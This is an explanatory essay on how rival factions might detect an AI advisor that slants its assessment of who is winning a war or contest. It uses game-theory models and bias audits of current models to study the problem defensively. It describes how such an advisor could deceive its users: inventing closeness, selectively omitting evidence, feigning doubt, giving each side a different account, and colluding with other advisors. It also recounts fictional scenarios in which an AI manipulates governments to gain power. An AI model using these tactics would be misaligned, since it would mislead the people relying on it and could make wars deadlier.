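# How rivals can check whether an AI advisor is slanting its assessment of who is winning

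## Why would an AI advisor misstate how close a contest is?

An AI advisor is a computer system that people in a contest, such as a war, an election or a race between firms to develop the same product, consult about their own strength, their rival's strength and what to do next. Today it is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft analysis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, points out that militaries already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. Such a system can be wrong by accident, like any analyst, but it might also gain from giving a wrong answer, especially one that makes the contest look closer than it is.

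The leaders of two rival human factions, A and B, need to know the balance, which means the factions' relative chances of winning, stated as a probability where possible. Military planners usually receive a probability of victory, so *The Prompt War* (2025), an experiment on how an AI decides about military interventions, includes one among its variables. Closeness is how near the balance is to the point where modest extra help would decide the contest. A swing player is a third party whose support could change who wins, such as an undecided ally or a weapons supplier.

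Suppose the AI is itself a swing player. Both factions want its help with planning, engineering and defence against hackers, and both rely on it to tell them how close the contest is. Its help is worth more when the contest is closer, so it has an incentive to say the contest is close, just as a roofer has an incentive to say a roof needs replacing.

An assessment is slanted when it departs systematically from what the evidence supports, whatever the cause. For example, a model might drift towards fifty-fifty because its training rewarded cautious answers, or flatter whoever is asking. The slant is strategic if the advisor produces it because the resulting false belief serves its ends. An advisor need not have a mind to have ends in this sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those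 its makers intended) could be dangerous only if it were conscious, since training can instil strategic behaviour either way.

An AI advisor can slant its assessment of who is winning in four ways. The crudest is to report a false number, such as giving A a 55% chance of winning when the evidence supports 90%. It can also mislead through selective evidence without saying anything false, for example by describing B's new missiles at length, omitting that B has hardly any crews who can fire them, and letting A's staff draw the conclusion. It can report the facts accurately but misstate how much certainty they justify, as when it says a lopsided war is too uncertain to predict. Finally, an AI that advises both factions can give them different accounts, each of which sounds reasonable to the people who hear it. Anyone can score a false number once the contest is over, but an omission is much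 harder to catch afterwards, and contradictory accounts are discovered only if somebody compares them.

### What belief in a close race is worth

A small calculation gives a feel for the incentive. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a faction at 90% has odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: zero in an even contest, about 2.2 at 90%. Let the AI's help add one unit to a faction's log-odds, which amounts to multiplying its odds by e, or roughly 2.72. A faction with probability p of winning then moves to

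p′ = ep / (1 − p + ep)

and the help is worth the difference, p′ − p.

If A has a 90% chance of winning, the help raises its odds from 9 to about 24.5 and its chance to 96%, a gain of 6 points. If A has a 50% chance, the help raises its odds from 1 to 2.72 and its chance to 73%, a gain of 23 points. If A's leaders put a fixed value on winning and care only about their chance of winning, the most they should give the AI in return for its help is proportional to the gain. So an AI that convinces a faction with a 90% chance that its chance is only 50% raises that maximum almost fourfold without becoming any more useful.

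The most effective lie is that a faction is narrowly behind, rather than exactly even. Help raises a faction's chance of winning most when it moves the faction from just below even to an equal distance above, here from log-odds of −0.5 to +0.5. A faction that believes the lie thinks it has about a 38% chance without help and 62% with it, a gain of 24.5 points.

Political fundraisers may have learned that donors give more when told their candidate is barely losing. In *The Motivating Power of Under-Confidence*, Rogers and Moore (2014) reported two field experiments, with over a million observations, in which emails stressing polls that showed the candidate barely losing raised 55% more than emails stressing polls that showed him barely winning. They later had the paper removed from its series, so the figure deserves little weight. They also reported that uncommitted voters prefer a candidate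 who is barely ahead, which suggests that the most useful claim about the race depends on the audience.

The AI can get part of the effect without giving a false estimate. Suppose it tells A that it can't tell whether A stands at 90% or at 50%, and calls the two equally likely. The expected gain from its help is then 14.6 points, more than double the 6 points under an honest assessment. The AI can easily feign this doubt, and A would struggle to distinguish it from modesty.

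An AI advisor gains little by giving rival factions conflicting assessments instead of the same false one. Suppose the true balance is 90 to 10. If the AI tells both factions that the contest is fifty-fifty, its help looks worth 23 points to each. If it tells each faction "you are at 38%", its help looks worth 24.5 points, but the two figures add up to only 76% in a contest that one of them must win. The factions could find that contradiction by comparing notes, so a careful liar would probably forgo the extra 1.5 points and tell both the same thing.

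The belief that makes an AI's help most valuable to a faction depends on the contest success function, economists' term for a rule that turns the two sides' efforts into chances of winning. The log-odds example uses a "difference form", p = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y)), where only the gap between the efforts x and y matters. Hirshleifer was the first to study that family, according to *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023). A common alternative, used in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (2018), is the ratio form, f(x) / (f(x) + f(y)), where each side's share of the total matters. In the simplest case, f(x) = x, if the AI's help equals a third of the two factions' combined effort, it raises a faction's chance of winning by (1 − p) / 4. This gain has no peak in the middle; it grows as the faction's estimate of its own chances falls, so the help seems to add most when the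 faction believes it is nearly beaten.

The answer changes again if the AI will go to the rival when a faction turns it down. In the log-odds version, A then compares having the extra unit with B having it, and the difference is greatest when the contest is exactly even. The table gives the value of the help, in percentage points, under each assumption.

| Chance the faction believes it has | Log-odds: help or no help | Log-odds: help, or the rival gets it | Ratio form: help or no help |
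|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.1 | 19.3 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.4 | 40.2 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 46.2 | 12.5 |
| 38% | 24.5 | 44.1 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 13.2 | 19.3 | 22.5 |

All three versions imply that a faction well ahead will pay more if it believes its lead is thin. They disagree about a faction well behind, which will pay more if it believes it has nearly caught up under the log-odds assumptions, but if it believes it is close to defeat under the ratio assumption.

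Believing that a contest is close can also make the rivals fight harder. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models a two-player contest from the ratio family. With stakes and costs fixed, each side's best effort is proportional to √ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ is its odds of winning. The expression equals 0.5 when the odds are even and 0.3 when they are 9 to 1, so the same factions would fight about two-thirds harder in the even contest. An AI that overstates how close a war is could therefore increase the bloodshed as well as its own earnings.

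These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows how much an AI's help would add to a side's log-odds of winning a real war, and the calculations leave out leaders' budgets, fears and reputations.

### Motives, and where they fail

The AI might want something other than money in return for its help, such as computing power, access to military systems, or authority to act without asking permission. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) listed biased information from AI assistants among the ways misaligned systems could gain control as users delegate more decisions to them.

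*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the forecasters at AI Futures Project, describes a misaligned AI that spreads copies of itself after the United States shuts it down. It contacts dozens of governments and tells them that without its help the Americans will leave them behind for good. The governments that accept give it computing power and, in time, control over weapons. The AI also secretly strengthens hackers and terrorist groups, because desperate leaders hand over more, and it eventually uses what it has gathered as leverage in a deal with a rival AI. Most of this plan involves creating real danger, but misreporting the balance of power would make leaders just as desperate with less effort.

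*AI 2027*, the scenario that story builds on, comes closer to simple slanting. In one of its endings, an AI convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons and promises arms that can resist them, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries speed up their military buildup and cut red tape for factories that AI runs. A few critics notice that the AI is selective, playing down arguments for actions that would go against its interests, but nobody listens to them.

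An AI advisor has this motive only if it has a stake in how much the factions want its help. Without that stake, it may still be wrong, even consistently, but it has no reason to prefer one error to another.

An AI whose goals favour a quick end to the contest would instead overstate the gap, so that the weaker side gives up. An AI that favours A would want B to stop trying, and could tell B either that victory is nearly certain or that all is lost. On the log-odds model, both claims make extra help look nearly worthless, but the flattering one works slightly better. The same help appears to add only 0.6 percentage points to B's chance of winning if B believes it stands at 99%, against 1.7 points if B believes it stands at 1%. An AI could favour one side because of a training accident or because the people behind it intended it to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how the head of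 an AI company might build secret loyalties into its models, in which case a rival who consulted one would be taking advice from an agent of the other side.

An AI might also slant its assessments strategically for benevolent reasons. One with a strong aversion to war might tell each faction that it would probably lose, hoping that both would negotiate. Leaders who learned of this would have good reason to distrust its next estimate. A check that looks only for exaggerated closeness would miss several of these cases.

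### Whether the advice would move anyone

Slanted estimates do little harm if leaders ignore them. An early test of whether people follow an AI's advice used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, write their moves secretly and reveal them simultaneously. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO, a superhuman Diplomacy AI, into an advisor that watched the board and suggested moves and messages. They ran 12 games with 41 players and 1,070 player turns. Each turn, they randomly assigned every player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and veterans 6.4%. Players who received both kinds of advice made the largest gains, and with both, novices performed about as well as veterans.

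Those acceptance rates probably understate the influence, because Gu and colleagues found that advice could help players who read it and then did something else. But the study was small, and the advisor had no motive to mislead anyone. The study does show that novices rely on advice, and a government facing a kind of war it has never fought is more like a novice than it may realize.

Military training may help people resist wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice that was sometimes wrong and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 young members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier trials where an AI advised them, and the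 public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8% and 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials.

This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets could check each aircraft against a guide to wing and tail shapes, and no such guide exists for judging the balance of a war. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the advisor as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), so a good reputation gives an advisor more influence whether or not its advice on the question at hand is reliable.

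Newer systems can also argue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people about British policy questions. On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The advantage seems to come from how much the AI says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

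Listeners could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had made things up, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. The effects faded with time. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, but a leader who consults the same advisor every morning has no such break in which the effect could fade. The participants were online volunteers discussing policy with a stranger, however, and a general with an intelligence staff may be harder to persuade.

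### How much of this is hypothetical

Some of this reliance already exists. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used an AI system called Maven extensively in the war against Iran to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. But that work is targeting, and helping to pick targets is not the same as assessing who will win. Mazarr (2026) goes further in *AI as Strategist*, imagining states whose AI strategists play mostly against one another while leaders slide into "cognitive surrender", his term for handing one's judgment to the machine. He calls this a radical future and describes his own experiments with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as anecdotal.

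The motive is much more speculative. There is no publicly known case of an AI misstating how close a real contest is to make itself more valuable. Whether current models slant such assessments for any reason is a separate question that experiments can address. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar on the broader risk that AI systems will seek power against their makers' wishes. Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger to humanity is large or that there is none.

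## When can the word of an interested advisor be believed?

People take advice every day from roofers, brokers and doctors who stand to gain from it, and some of that advice is honest. Economists study when to believe such advice using models of cheap talk, which means statements that a speaker can make without effort or expense and that the listener cannot verify at the time. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", where a speaker can hide information but cannot lie. A's staff can verify an AI's count of the tanks in a satellite photograph by looking at the photograph, but they cannot yet check its judgment that B's government will keep fighting through the winter, so that judgment is cheap talk.

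### What one advisor can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who gives a message to a listener, whose decision then affects them both. Their interests only partly overlap. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals just which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose A's leaders must decide what share of their budget to spend on the AI's help. The right share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. The AI knows the right share and wants A to spend 10 percentage points more. If the leaders believed the exact figures it gave, the AI would add 10 points to each. The leaders would learn to subtract 10, the AI would start adding 20, and soon the leaders could learn nothing from the exact figures.

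A vaguer claim can be believed. Suppose the AI can say only "low", for a right share under 30%, or "high", for anything above. The leaders then spend the average of the range, 15% or 65%. If the right share is 20%, the AI would like them to spend 30%. Saying "low" truthfully leads them to spend 15 points less than that, while exaggerating by saying "high" leads them to spend 35 points more, so the AI tells the truth.

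An advisor can convey less detail the further its interests are from the listener's. In this example, an AI that wants 2 extra points can convey five ranges, one that wants 5 points can convey three, and one that wants 25 or more can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that communication is more informative when the parties' preferences are more similar. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

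The AI in this example does not want A to overspend without limit, perhaps because it would lose A as a customer if A went bankrupt. An AI whose pay simply rises with the help A thinks it needs would always choose the message that raises spending most, so its messages would carry no information. An advisor's word is therefore informative only if the advisor loses by exaggerating too much.

### Mediators who want peace, and advisors who profit from war

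*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) applies the theory of cheap talk to mediators. In its model, country 1 holds something that country 2 wants and must decide how much of it to concede. Country 1 doesn't know how much country 2 wants to avoid war, so it can't tell what the smallest concession that would prevent one is. A mediator has imperfect evidence about this and tells country 1 whether country 2 seems willing or reluctant to fight. Country 1 concedes more if it believes that country 2 is willing to fight.

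Kydd found that a mediator who is on a country's side can be more credible to that country than a neutral one. A mediator who cares only about peace always wants the country to concede more, so it will warn that the opponent is willing to fight whatever the evidence shows. The country knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator on the country's side also dislikes needless concessions, so it would say if the opponent seemed reluctant to fight. The country can therefore believe that mediator when it warns of war.

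Kydd's illustrative values show how strong the temptation to lie is. Country 1 has a 40% chance of winning a war and holds 60% of the disputed good, and the mediator's evidence is right 60% of the time. Suppose the evidence suggests that country 2 is reluctant. If the mediator says so and country 1 believes it, country 1 insists on keeping 50% of the good and the risk of war is 20%. If the mediator lies, country 1 settles for about 42% and the risk falls to about 3%.

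Kydd measures bias on a scale where 0 means neutral and 1 means the mediator cares about the division as much as country 1 does. At these parameter values, and if war harms the mediator as much as it harms country 1, only a mediator with a bias between about 0.78 and 1.38 is honest whatever its evidence shows. A mediator with a higher bias cares so much about country 1's share that it would urge country 1 to hold firm even when country 1 would rather concede.

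Kydd's two main cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, as NATO bombed Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks. The Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed them because Russia was on his side.

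These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Kydd cites a counterargument by Andrew Stigler, who held that Russia's preferences no longer matched Milosevic's and that the threat of invasion was unimportant. Milosevic had also endured about three months of bombing, which may have been enough to persuade him. Kydd also cites a study by Patrick Regan in which conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. That fits the theory, but it could also be that neutral parties take on harder conflicts.

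An AI that advises both factions can't be on both sides. If A trusts its reports about B's resolve because it favours A, then B has no reason to trust its reports about A.

Kydd's mediator also has evidence of its own. In *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) showed that a go-between who knows only what the two sides tell it about private matters, such as their resolve, can achieve nothing they could not achieve by talking directly. Each side has the same reason to lie to the go-between as to its enemy. Fey and Ramsay contrast this with Robert Gates's mission to India and Pakistan in 1990, when he brought the results of American intelligence and war games. An AI that knows B's resolve only from its chats with B's leaders is in the go-between's position, so its report would be worth little even if the AI were perfectly honest.

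Kydd explicitly assumes that the mediator loses something if bargaining fails, which rules out anyone who gains from prolonging the conflict. An AI that sells help to the combatants might violate that assumption. Suppose the mediator instead gains from war, by as much as the loss Kydd assumes. A neutral mediator would then want country 1 to concede less, so it would always say the opponent is reluctant. When the evidence suggests the opponent is resolved, that lie raises the risk of war from 5% to 30%.

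Favouring one side no longer makes the mediator honest either. The profiteer would have to favour country 2 by more than 1.38 on Kydd's scale to admit that country 2 is resolved, but by less than 0.78 to admit that it is reluctant. No mediator can meet both conditions, and at these values they conflict for any profit from war, however small. Assuming the opposite of what the mediator says would not help, because it would anticipate this and reverse its statements.

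A profiteer's advice may be unreliable even when it goes against the profiteer's own interest, as when an AI that benefits from a war tells A to make peace. Kydd mentions a model by Randall Calvert in which advice against an advisor's known bias is highly informative, but Calvert's advisors follow fixed habits. A strategic advisor would notice that A believes such advice and give it whenever doing so served the advisor's interests.

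All these models treat advice as a single exchange, so the advisor has no reputation to protect.

### Provocation in public

A third party may be able to stir up a conflict even if everyone knows what it wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, modelled two leaders who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Each leader privately knows how much acting hawkishly would hurt them, and each is more inclined to act hawkishly if the other is likely to. A provocateur in country A knows its own leader's inclination. It wants that leader to be hawkish and the leader of country B to be dovish, but it can only make a public statement.

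The provocateur speaks up only when A's leader is a waverer, who would choose peace if left alone but war if frightened. B's leader hears the provocation, expects A to turn hawkish, and becomes hawkish too. A's leader foresees this and does the same. Silence also makes conflict more likely, because B's leader infers from it that A's leader is not a waverer, which rules out many of the people who would have chosen peace. Baliga and Sjöström show that even the most hawkish leaders would be better off without the provocateur.

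The statement has to be public. The provocateur knows only what A's leader already knows, so that leader learns nothing from the statement. A's leader reacts because B's leader has heard it too.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested this game with 200 people in Mexico City. Players drew private costs between 0 and 95 points, and the third party could publicly announce only the hawkish or the dovish action. In some groups the third party was a provocateur, in others it was a peacemaker who wanted both players to be dovish, and some pairs played without a third party. In theory, players with these payoffs would act hawkishly 50% of the time without a third party. With a provocateur, this would rise to about 81% for the player whose cost the provocateur knows and about 75% for the other.

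That did not happen. Players acted hawkishly 36.4% of the time when alone and 33.8% of the time with a provocateur, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a peacemaker, the figure fell to 18.5%. About half of the provocateurs' messages were hawkish, compared with the roughly 11% that the theory predicted, and the messages had no clear relation to the cost the provocateur had seen.

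Yet the players were more hawkish after a hawkish message and more dovish after a dovish one, even though the messages were uninformative. A dovish message from a provocateur worked about as well as one from a peacemaker. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that a public message acts as what Thomas Schelling called a focal point, helping each player guess what the other will do. People who had first played without a third party did not respond significantly to peacemakers, but they still responded to provocateurs.

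The players all knew exactly what the third party stood to gain, but this did little to protect them. They were risking small sums, and generals may be more careful. Still, an AI that publicly called a war inevitable might make war more likely, even if nobody thought it had special information.

### A second opinion

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it is always better if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing biases, letting the experts rebut each other can bring out the whole truth.

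Whether the second expert hears the first makes a difference. Suppose the right share of A's budget to spend on help is 30%, and two AIs both want A to spend 10 points too much. If one has already said 40%, the other will agree. But suppose they answer without hearing each other, and A's leaders always act on the lower figure. If one AI says 30%, the other gains nothing by saying 40%, because the leaders will ignore it, so both might as well tell the truth.

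In a 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini showed that this rule is fragile. If an advisor occasionally misreads the evidence, the lower figure will sometimes be a mistake, so sensible leaders will stop following it blindly. Once they give the higher figure some weight, advisors can again gain by exaggerating. He proved that when the question is a single number, no equilibrium in which both advisors truthfully reveal everything survives even a tiny chance of such mistakes.

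Advisors with opposite biases pose a related difficulty when they report simultaneously. The listener can learn the full truth if the range of possible truths is wide compared with the biases, but may have to react strangely to contradictory reports. In one of Battaglini's examples, certain pairs of conflicting reports lead the listener to conclude that the truth lies at an extreme end of the range. Nothing in the reports supports that conclusion, which serves only to deter lying. Battaglini calls such equilibria a theoretical possibility and does not claim that any of them is plausible.

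The advice to seek out opposite biases also depends on how the listener makes decisions. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second expert can help even if it is as biased as the first, and the decision maker prefers equal biases to opposite ones. The decision maker in that model can gain by committing in advance to an "element of surprise". Leaders in the cheap talk models cannot commit to anything, and simply do what seems best after hearing the reports. (Payment schemes that reward the more accurate predictor change the incentives again.)

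### Asking each advisor about the right thing

The main result of Battaglini (2002) is that when a question has several dimensions and there are several senders, the listener can learn the whole truth, however large the conflict of interest. The exceptions are special cases, such as when the senders' biases point in exactly the same direction.

In the simplest case, one AI sells protection against hackers and another sells missile defence. Each wants A to overspend on its own product but has no stake in the other's. A's leaders should believe the hacking specialist about missiles and the missile specialist about hacking. Neither can gain by lying about its own product, because the leaders ignore what it says on that subject.

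The trick also works if both AIs have a stake in everything, as long as their stakes differ. Suppose an air AI wants A to overspend by $2 billion on aircraft and $1 billion on ships, while a naval AI wants A to overspend by $1 billion on aircraft and $2 billion on ships. Each AI's loss grows with the squared distance between A's spending and the spending that AI wants. The true needs are $10 billion for aircraft and $4 billion for ships.

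A's leaders ask the naval AI for twice the aircraft need plus the ship need, and the honest answer is 24. They ask the air AI for the aircraft need plus twice the ship need, and the honest answer is 18. From these two answers, the leaders can work out that the aircraft need is 10 and the ship need is 4.

If the air AI inflates its answer from 18 to 21, the equations give 9 for aircraft and 6 for ships. The air AI wanted 12 and 5, so A has moved in the wrong direction on aircraft and overshot on ships. The squared distance from the air AI's target rises from 5 to 10. If the air AI lowers its answer to 15, the equations give 11 and 2, and the squared distance is again 10. So the leaders have asked the air AI for the one combination it has no reason to distort.

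To choose these questions, the leaders need to know which way each advisor is biased. They can guess from a carmaker's accounts what it wants, but they may not know what an AI wants, or whether it wants anything.

They also need to be making more than one decision. When everything feeds into one choice, such as how strict a rule should be, each advisor has a stake in every fact. Battaglini opens with the American debate over the Clean Air Act in 1977, when environmentalists talked mostly about health and the car industry talked mostly about jobs. Carmakers who wanted weak rules had reason to play down the health effects too, so applying his method would take more than asking them about health and the environmentalists about jobs.

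That is a serious problem for assessing a war. The balance is a single number, although the facts behind it, such as fuel, crews and morale, have many dimensions. Two AIs that both gain from making the war look close have an incentive to shade all of those facts towards that conclusion. Their biases then point in the same direction, and the method fails.

Biases that point in nearly the same direction are almost as bad in practice as biases that point in exactly the same direction. Suppose one AI wants A to overspend equally on aircraft and ships, and the other wants an extra $1.10 spent on ships for every extra dollar spent on aircraft. The equations still have a solution, but a $1 billion error in one report can make both estimates wrong by $10 billion. Battaglini's equilibrium still holds if advisors make rare mistakes, but it assumes that they otherwise see the truth perfectly. He notes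 that models in which experts see only samples of evidence are more realistic, but too difficult to solve in general when there are several dimensions.

His construction also assumes that any combination of needs is possible, so every pair of reports describes a possible state of the world. But real quantities have limits. If the naval AI reports 5 and the air AI reports 12, the equations imply that A needs a negative number of aircraft. The leaders must then decide how to interpret an impossible pair of reports, and the advisors' honesty may depend on that decision.

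Laboratory tests partly support the idea. *An experimental analysis of multidimensional cheap talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a simple version with two issues and two possibilities for each. Listeners could learn more from two senders than from one, but how much they learned depended on details such as the number of messages available. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) found that senders' messages revealed the full truth in some settings but usually revealed only part of it.

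### One advisor, two audiences

Rivals could also ask a shared AI to advise them in public. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) compares what a sender can credibly tell two listeners separately with what it can credibly tell them together.

Suppose an AI sells help to two rival factions, A and B, and knows whether B's army is strong or weak. A buys more help if it thinks B's army is strong, and B buys more if it thinks its own army is weak. In private, the AI would tell A that B's army is strong and tell B that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither should believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. If the two lies are worth the same amount to the AI, anything it says in public gains it as much from one customer as it loses from the other, so it has no reason to lie. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. If A is a much bigger customer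 than B, the AI will always say that B's army is strong, and making the claim in public doesn't make it more believable.

Mutual discipline, in which speaking to both factions together keeps the AI honest, works only if the AI wants them to believe different things. If the AI wants both to think the contest is close when it isn't, it can lie as easily in public as in private.

Making advice public can also silence an honest advisor. An AI loyal to A might privately warn A's leaders that their air defences are failing, but it would not say so with B listening. Farrell and Gibbons call it subversion when a second listener prevents communication that would have worked with the first alone. A government would therefore be foolish to require all its military advice to be public.

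### Advisors who act separately

The results on multiple advisors assume that each one chooses its report to serve itself, taking the other's report as given. Without that assumption, the rule of acting on the lower figure fails. Two AIs that want A to spend 10 points too much could agree to report 40% when the truth is 30%. Neither would want to break the agreement, because a lower report would reduce A's spending and a higher one would not affect it.

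Battaglini claims that his equilibrium prevents this kind of collusion, and the air and naval AIs show why. Both would be better off if A overspent by $1.5 billion on aircraft and the same on ships, which they could achieve by each adding 4.5 to its answer. But if the naval AI adds 4.5 as agreed, the air AI does best to add only 3.6. The naval AI would then do best to add 2.88, and so on, with each exaggerating 80% as much as the other until neither exaggerates at all.

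This protection has limits, which Battaglini partly acknowledges. It holds when losses grow with the square of the distance, as in the example, but he notes that it can fail for other preferences. It also relies on each AI breaking the agreement as soon as it benefits from doing so. Advisors that could bind themselves to a joint plan, or that wanted the same thing, could keep to the agreement. A's leaders would then think they had two advisors but would in effect have one, and could learn no more than its bias allows.

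## Do current AI systems already slant their assessments of conflicts?

Current AI systems do slant their accounts of conflicts, in the sense that their answers change with details that should make no difference. Researchers test for this by asking the same question twice with one change. They either translate the question (a language swap) or exchange the countries' names in the same story, so that the attacker becomes the victim (a role swap). If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one departs from what the evidence supports. Researchers can detect this without knowing the right answer, which helps because people may dispute the facts of a war for decades.

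Most of these audits concern blame, sympathy or casualties, and say little about how models judge who is winning.

### Changing the language

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in each of 100 airstrikes. Half were Israeli strikes on Palestinians and half were Turkish strikes on Kurds. They asked about each strike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the victims', giving the date and place each time. On average, the model's estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points).

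Those averages leave out answers that denied the strike or described some other event. GPT-3.5 gave 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. A surprising number of the Turkish answers described 13 Turks killed in a cave by Kurdish militants, although the question was about Turkish bombing of Kurds. If all the omitted answers are counted as zero deaths, the gap between the languages exceeds 50%.

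GPT-3.5's death tolls for Israeli strikes were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and the Arabic figures were probably less accurate. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the strikes in Arabic news reports, whose death tolls matched those in a standard database of political violence. GPT-3.5's figures in both languages were well above the reported tolls. The model probably gave the toll of a more famous strike when it could not retrieve that of a minor one. Rivals can ask a question in two languages to see whether the answers disagree, but they need an outside record to tell which answer is less accurate.

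GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a smaller test of its successor, GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict showed the same pattern. More recent models also change their answers depending on the language of the question.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements came in pairs, such as one blaming the war on NATO's expansion and another blaming it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model scored each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for 67,200 answers in total. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The resulting score can range from −100 (wholly pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (wholly pro-Russian).

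The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages drew more pro-Russian answers tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

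Some of this spread may come from poor comprehension, which might lead a model to give middling scores to both statements in a pair and so pull the result towards zero. That could explain the result for Sango, but probably not those for Russian or Mandarin, which these models handle well. Chupilkin also used machine translation, and automatic checks cannot guarantee that a statement about "legitimate" borders is equally strong in every language.

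The three models ranked countries in a similar order, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.76. A leader who checked Claude's answer against GPT's could therefore find that the two agreed even though both were slanted.

If Ukrainian and Russian officers consult the same model, each in their own language, each gets an account more favorable to their own side than the one the other gets. Nobody has shown that this extends to estimates of who is winning. If it does, the two sides' estimates would diverge, even without any intent by an AI to slant them. Steinert and Kazenwadel point out that scholars have long seen such gaps in information as a cause of armed conflict.

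Changing the language can shift models' statements in opposite directions. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play rival powers in an invented maritime crisis, with ten games in English and ten in Turkish. A seventh model scored how threatening each statement was, from 0 to 1. Llama 4, playing a state based on Greece, scored 0.65 in English and 0.77 in Turkish. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing a state based on the United States, scored 0.48 in English and 0.19 in Turkish. Only three of the twelve comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each model also played the same state in every game, so the difference between Llama and Gemini could be due to their roles.

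The language of a document can also affect how much weight a model gives it. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested how models choose between contradictory documents in different languages. Models from both East and West tended to discount Russian documents and favour Chinese ones, and the Eastern models did so more strongly. An intelligence officer who uploads Russian and English reports might therefore get a summary that gives the Russian ones too little weight, even if the officer asks a neutral question in English.

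### Changing the countries

Swapping two countries' roles can reveal favouritism within a single language. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used 61 invented violations of international law, from war crimes to offences at sea. They named one country as the attacker and another as the victim, then swapped the names and changed nothing else. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had to classify the crime, rate its severity and argue each side's case. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

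For pairs of countries in conflict or under political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, the models' average scores ran from 2.9 to 5.0. The control pairs, France and Germany and the made-up countries Estrygon and Barataria, also scored well above zero, because two long answers always differ somewhere. The better measure of slant is therefore the difference between the hostile pairs and the controls, which was 0.5 points for the most even-handed model and 2.1 for the least.

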